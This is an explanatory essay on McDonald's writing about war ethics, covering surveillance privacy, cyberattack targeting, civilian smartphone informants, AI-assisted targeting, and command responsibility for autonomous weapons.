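The other half of individualism, the view that only individuals matter, is harder to refute. McDonald says privacy is a social good, so mass surveillance harms a society in ways that a list of individual victims leaves out. People who think the army is listening may stop speaking freely or going to meetings. But an individualist can answer that the harm to society is just the sum of the harms to these people. McDonald objects that nobody could calculate that sum in practice. He may be right, but that doesn't prove that anything besides individuals matters.

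McDonald cites theorists who think privacy harms can happen without any human acting. The Iraqi database helps to show why, since a file that nobody has read can still become part of a hit list. An individualist might also deny that software invades anyone's privacy until a human looks at the results. On that view, if analysts in the invented example opened only the files of the 1,100 or so people on the first list, nobody else's privacy would have been invaded.

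Even a complete refutation of individualism would not settle the larger dispute because, as Lazar warns, some individualists defend the traditional rules and some collectivists are revisionists.

### When finding out is itself an attack

McDonald had examined a similar problem, which he calls the access problem, in "Blind Justice?", a chapter on electronic attacks that King's College London lists under 2017. An army that wants to disable an enemy's computer network usually has to break in before it can learn what the network does. McDonald argues in the abstract that a hacker without significant inside help cannot know this beforehand, and so cannot be certain that breaking in will do no harm. If the break-in counts as an attack, the rule of distinction collapses, because the attacker has to attack to find out whether the target is military.

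The hacker also faces a boundary problem, because they may not know where the system ends or what it is connected to. A network that serves an air-defence battery might also serve a clinic. A "levels problem" arises when people have to answer for what autonomous software, such as a virus, does after they release it. McDonald thinks these problems can be overcome, but not by simply borrowing an idea of distinction that people developed for dealing with one another.

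### Civilians with smartphones

Civilians also gather military information. In *Digital Connectivity and Digital Informants in War*, a chapter for Feldstein and Ford's collection *The Digital in War* (2025), McDonald argues that smartphones have made casual informants much more dangerous to soldiers. In the past, a villager who reported seeing a tank might have been wrong about its type or location, but a photograph can show both and reach distant gunners almost at once.

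Such an informant becomes a lawful target only if sending the photograph counts as taking a direct part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepted in 2023 that digital acts can count, but it interprets the grounds for attacking such people very narrowly. At the extreme, a civilian could lose protection only if an attack directly used her information, and only for the second or so she took to send it. McDonald calls this unworkable because no soldier could know how the enemy would use the message, or could time an attack to the moment she sent it.

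A broader rule might expose far too many people. Suppose a researcher works out a missile launcher's location from public photographs and posts it online, where an army finds it. She has done the same analysis as someone who sends it directly to the army. McDonald doubts that any principle can include digital informants without also including a huge range of ordinary internet users.

McDonald is right about the dilemma, but the restrictive rule is less absurd than he suggests. In practice it protects nearly all civilians with telephones, which a humanitarian organisation may want even though it puts soldiers at more risk. Soldiers can still move, jam signals or detain a suspect, though McDonald warns that detention can backfire, for example when the suspect is a child and the whole town is watching.

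McDonald advises armies to train soldiers for these encounters and governments to be careful about what they ask of civilians. Ukraine's general platform for government services includes tools for reporting Russian forces. These give its army useful information, but if people cannot use other public services without also having the reporting tools, it becomes harder for them to stay neutral. Combining the two could also give an enemy a reason to search everybody's phone, which would be another privacy harm.

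In his other 2025 chapter, McDonald asks "Who are participants in non-military warfare?" The chapter appears in Jonsson and Käihkö's *Non-Military Warfare*, a book about how states use cyberattacks, disinformation, political manipulation and law alongside or instead of armed force. In the Swedish Defence University's *When war is no longer fought only with weapons* (2025), Jonsson says these methods require new thinking about participation, victory and defeat.

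### Targeting with AI

McDonald expects the problem of deciding who counts as a participant to grow as armies code such distinctions into AI targeting systems. Wilde (2025) argues in *A digitized, efficient model of war* that automated targeting had reached a new height in wars from Ukraine to Gaza. The United States now uses Maven Smart System in its war with Iran. In the March 2026 podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the reporter Katrina Manson says that about 179 data feeds, including signals intelligence, go into Maven. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 7,800 by late March, and Manson reports that Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude helped to speed up the targeting. She does not say how many of the targets Maven found. One commander checking 1,000 targets in a day would have less than a minute and a half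 for each, so Smith's conscientious leader would have to rely on the institution even more heavily. Ford, who co-edited *The Digital in War*, writes of the same conflict that military systems and civilian data infrastructures now overlap. Commanders must still do what they can to verify that a target is military, but McDonald observes that the law of armed conflict contains almost nothing on the privacy of the people whose data they use for this.

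## What does McDonald say about autonomous weapons and military AI?

In 2019 McDonald published a chapter, "Autonomous Agents and Command Responsibility", in the *Routledge Handbook of War, Law and Technology*, edited by James Gow and three colleagues. The publisher's contents list has no summary of the chapter, so it shows the subject but not McDonald's argument. In the handbook's introduction, Rachel Kerr asks whether new military technologies cause new problems or only make old ones worse. Command responsibility is a good test of this, because lawyers developed it to deal with an old problem, commanders who let their soldiers commit crimes.

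Under the doctrine, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. In the most famous early case, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death in 1945 for failing to control his troops, who had murdered thousands of civilians in the Philippines.

### A truck in a valley

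Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility*, divide the doctrine into three elements: a superior and a subordinate, the superior's knowledge of the crime, and a failure to prevent or punish it. They apply these elements to autonomous cyber weapons, but an invented case with a physical weapon is easier to follow.

Suppose a colonel releases an autonomous weapon over a valley to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers. After forty minutes, it finds a farm truck carrying irrigation pipes, classifies it as a launcher and destroys it, killing the driver and his two sons. Nobody in the colonel's headquarters chose the truck as a target or wanted to hurt a civilian.

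The colonel has no obvious subordinate. He chose where to send the weapon and when it had to stop, but the weapon can't understand the law or refuse an unlawful order. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* raises this objection. The doctrine presupposes a relationship between people, and controlling a person is different from controlling a weapon. The doctrine would fit better if a captain under the colonel launched the weapon knowing that it could not tell pipes from rockets. The captain could then be the subordinate, and the colonel might be liable for failing to stop him.

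The colonel's knowledge is also a problem. The weapon chose the truck in seconds, and he heard about it afterwards. He may have known from tests that the weapon sometimes made mistakes, but that is not obviously the same as knowing about a crime. Every general knows that a few soldiers in a large army will probably commit crimes, and this alone doesn't make the general guilty of them. Software that learns from examples is especially hard to predict. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, warns that such systems are prone to strange and possibly catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily avoid.

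If the colonel reads a report about the dead family the next morning and then releases an identical weapon over the same road, he can no longer say that he had no warning.

The colonel could have prevented the strike only if he had a working video link, enough time and a way to call the weapon off. Punishing a machine makes no sense. Engineers can rewrite its software or take it out of service, which may prevent another death, but neither is a punishment.

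There may not even have been a crime for the colonel to prevent. Whether an attack on civilians is a war crime depends partly on the attacker's state of mind, and a machine has no guilty mind. Rethinking SLIC, a research project on secondary liability for international crimes, warns that the nearest person who could be liable may be only remotely connected to the harm. But a human gunner who honestly mistook the pipes for rockets would usually not have committed that crime either. The American military said nobody faced war crimes charges over the Kunduz hospital because the crew had not known they were attacking a hospital. So the law already holds nobody criminally responsible for many civilian deaths, and autonomous weapons could make such deaths more common.

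### Is there a responsibility gap?

Many philosophers and lawyers fear a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a death like the driver's. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of this argument in 2007. He argued that the programmers may have warned that the weapon would make mistakes, the commander could not have predicted this one, and punishing a machine is pointless. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths. In his first book, McDonald placed a similar condition on targeted killing.

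Oimann, in *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps*, thinks command responsibility is worth considering as a way to close the responsibility gap, even though it developed to govern dealings between people. Command responsibility concerns someone else's crime, but the colonel can also be held to account for his own decision to release the weapon.

Suppose in tests the weapon mistook one civilian truck in 500 for a launcher. If five civilian trucks are likely to pass through a desert valley while it is searching, the colonel should expect 0.01 wrongful strikes. If 1,000 use the road on market day, he should expect two. He can know that releasing the weapon on market day will probably kill civilians, even though he can't know which trucks it will hit. He chooses the day and place, and a court can examine that choice much as it would examine a decision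 to shell the road.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) takes a similar view, treating AI as the latest step in a long effort to put distance between soldiers and the people they kill, after artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons. It argues that AI does not fundamentally change the morality of war, and that commanders must foresee what their weapons will do and remain answerable for the effects.

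That reply is convincing for market day, although a criminal conviction might still be difficult. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who besieged Sarajevo, the Yugoslav tribunal held that recklessly attacking civilians could be a crime. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which many lawyers think excludes recklessness. The colonel might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's rules but not under the ICC's. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that international criminal law assumes human criminals with intent, knowledge and control, and that its ways of assigning responsibility must now evolve. Those include command responsibility and liability for ordering, planning or assisting a crime.

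The reply is weaker if the weapon fails in a way that its tests gave no reason to expect. Perhaps nobody tested it on a truck loaded with pipes. The colonel relied on the people who tested it, who relied on the manufacturer's data, and each of them may have been only slightly careless. This resembles the "levels problem" McDonald raised about viruses in his chapter on electronic attacks.

Institutions can deal with some of this before a war. States that have joined the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons are lawful. In the handbook, Tony Gillespie, a former British defence technologist, argues that reviewers cannot separate a weapon from the system around it, but must draw a clear boundary somewhere or the review will never end. For the truck, the review might cover the software and its training images but perhaps not the tip that sent the weapon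 to the valley, in which case even a perfect review would not have helped if the tip was wrong.

The state can also answer for the strike when no individual can. It may owe the family compensation if the strike broke international law, though lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks it. Compensation and an honest inquiry would be worth a great deal to the family, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks a wrongful killing must have a culprit. In earlier work, McDonald accepted pattern-of-life targeting by the military but not by the CIA, because the military has mechanisms for assigning responsibility. By the same reasoning, an army that keeps no record of who tested, approved and released an autonomous weapon has a weak case for using it.

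Some defenders of autonomous weapons think critics ask too much of them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define these weapons too broadly and hold them to a stricter standard than the rule of distinction sets. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, because the law does not require that a weapon never hit a civilian. But it doesn't close the responsibility gap, since a weapon might make fewer mistakes than a human crew and still leave nobody to blame for the ones it makes.

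### What would human control involve?

Campaigners and diplomats often say that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they don't agree on what makes control meaningful. One common approach is to classify control by the person's role in the machine's decisions. A person "in the loop" must approve each strike, a person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, and a person "out of the loop" can neither supervise nor intervene once the weapon is active.

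These labels don't show how much control a person has over who dies. An officer in the loop might approve every target that appears on the screen, having only 30 seconds and no other information. The colonel is out of the loop after launch, but he could limit the weapon to one hour and a stretch of road that he knows civilians have left. He might then have more control than the officer.

*Command Responsibility* (2021), an article in an American national security law journal, proposes using command responsibility to define meaningful human control. The doctrine is attractive because states already know it and because it directs attention to what the commander knows and can do. Commanders would also have to investigate when a weapon behaved unexpectedly, which is a sensible replacement for the duty to punish subordinates, since a weapon can't be punished. In the truck example, the colonel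 would have to find out why the weapon misidentified pipes as rockets before anyone used it again.

The proposal works well as a set of duties but less well as a basis for convicting people, because the objection that a weapon is not a subordinate still applies. A state could avoid this problem by writing the duties into its own military law, making it an offence to release a weapon without understanding its limits, even if nobody died.

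### Remote warfare and the image of non-responsibility

Responsibility is also a main subject of McDonald's 2021 article on remote warfare, a term scholars use for drone strikes, special forces raids, private contractors and support for foreign fighters. He doubts that remote warfare is a distinct type of war. Armies use the same aircraft and special forces in ordinary wars, and researchers object to remote warfare for different reasons, such as killing without risk or secrecy. Fighting from a distance is not new either, since European empires used aircraft to control rebellious populations between the world wars.

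McDonald borrows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that things can have a "family resemblance" without all sharing one feature. He argues that in remote warfare the resemblance is between problems of legitimacy, meaning doubts about whether a state or government is acting rightly by the standards that apply to it. These problems concern military capabilities, which include bases, data links and trained people as well as weapons. He is mainly interested in capabilities that states build or use together.

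McDonald identifies four groups of problems. First, leaders can control distant violence more selectively than before. Second, states can help others use force without openly breaking international rules. Third, governments can get around opposition at home. Fourth, it becomes harder to establish who is responsible for what happened.

His example of a government getting around opposition comes from Britain. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted against military action in Syria, but the government later flew drones there to collect intelligence, which it could share with allies who were bombing. The example is imperfect, because the vote concerned the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons and the drones were part of a campaign against Islamic State. But it shows how a parliament that controls only bombing can lose control of activities that make bombing possible.

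Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, raises the same problem between states. Data links there helped crews in the United States control drones thousands of miles away. McDonald thinks the Americans would probably have found another route if Germany had refused, but Germany's cooperation made the strikes easier. Relatives of people killed in Yemen and Somalia sued the German government, and in 2019 a court ordered it to assess whether the American strikes in Yemen were lawful. A higher court overturned that order in 2020, and Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from two of the Yemenis in 2025. Those later rulings strengthen McDonald's point that a state can provide an essential part of a military operation and avoid formal responsibility for it.

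The part of the article most relevant to autonomous weapons is McDonald's discussion of surrogates. Andreas Krieg and Jean-Marc Rickli argue that states hand over the burden of war to surrogates, which can be people or machines. McDonald replies that states do not really get rid of responsibility this way, and instead create "an image of non-responsibility". His point is useful for the farm truck example, because an army that blames a software fault may explain how the family died, but it still chose the weapon and where and when to use it.

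Outsiders may struggle to prove this. McDonald observes that drone strikes are the easiest form of remote warfare to see and attribute, because they leave evidence that journalists and campaigners can examine. The data processing behind a strike is much harder to observe. An autonomous weapon might keep a better record of its own behaviour than a frightened soldier, but the army would hold that record and might not release it.

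McDonald thinks remote warfare is new largely because leaders can direct distant operations so closely. Barack Obama, for example, followed the raid that killed Osama bin Laden as it happened. A weapon that selects its own targets partly reverses this, since nobody directs the final choice. It may also need no constant data link, which would give a country like Germany one less opportunity to object.

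### War as a problem to manage

Students of war often distinguish its nature, which they take to be permanent, from its character, which changes over time. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* relies on this distinction when it says that AI is changing war's speed and reach but not its nature as a violent human activity. In *What Is War For?* (2023), McDonald argues that better weapons can help change war's character, but so can changes in how states interpret the law and in how people live.

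The smartphones McDonald later wrote about are a good example, since nobody designed them to find tanks. The same reasoning suggests that an account of military AI should cover the telephone networks and commercial software around a weapon, and the rules on who may use them. McDonald wrote the book during Russia's war in Ukraine, and in a podcast he explains why he focused on war in this century rather than its ancient origins (McDonald, 2023).

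The book also compares the view that people can and should eliminate war with the view that war is a permanent problem they have to manage. McDonald chooses management as a necessary step towards elimination, but admits that elimination may never happen. McDonald therefore treats the question of whether anyone can regulate armed conflict as central to the prospects for peace.

Banning autonomous weapons, like regulating them, can be a way of managing war. States agreed in 1995 to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, and many of them banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997, without expecting either agreement to end war. Someone who shares McDonald's general attitude could support a ban on autonomous weapons if armies would obey it, or prefer limits on where and for how long armies may use these weapons if a ban would fail.
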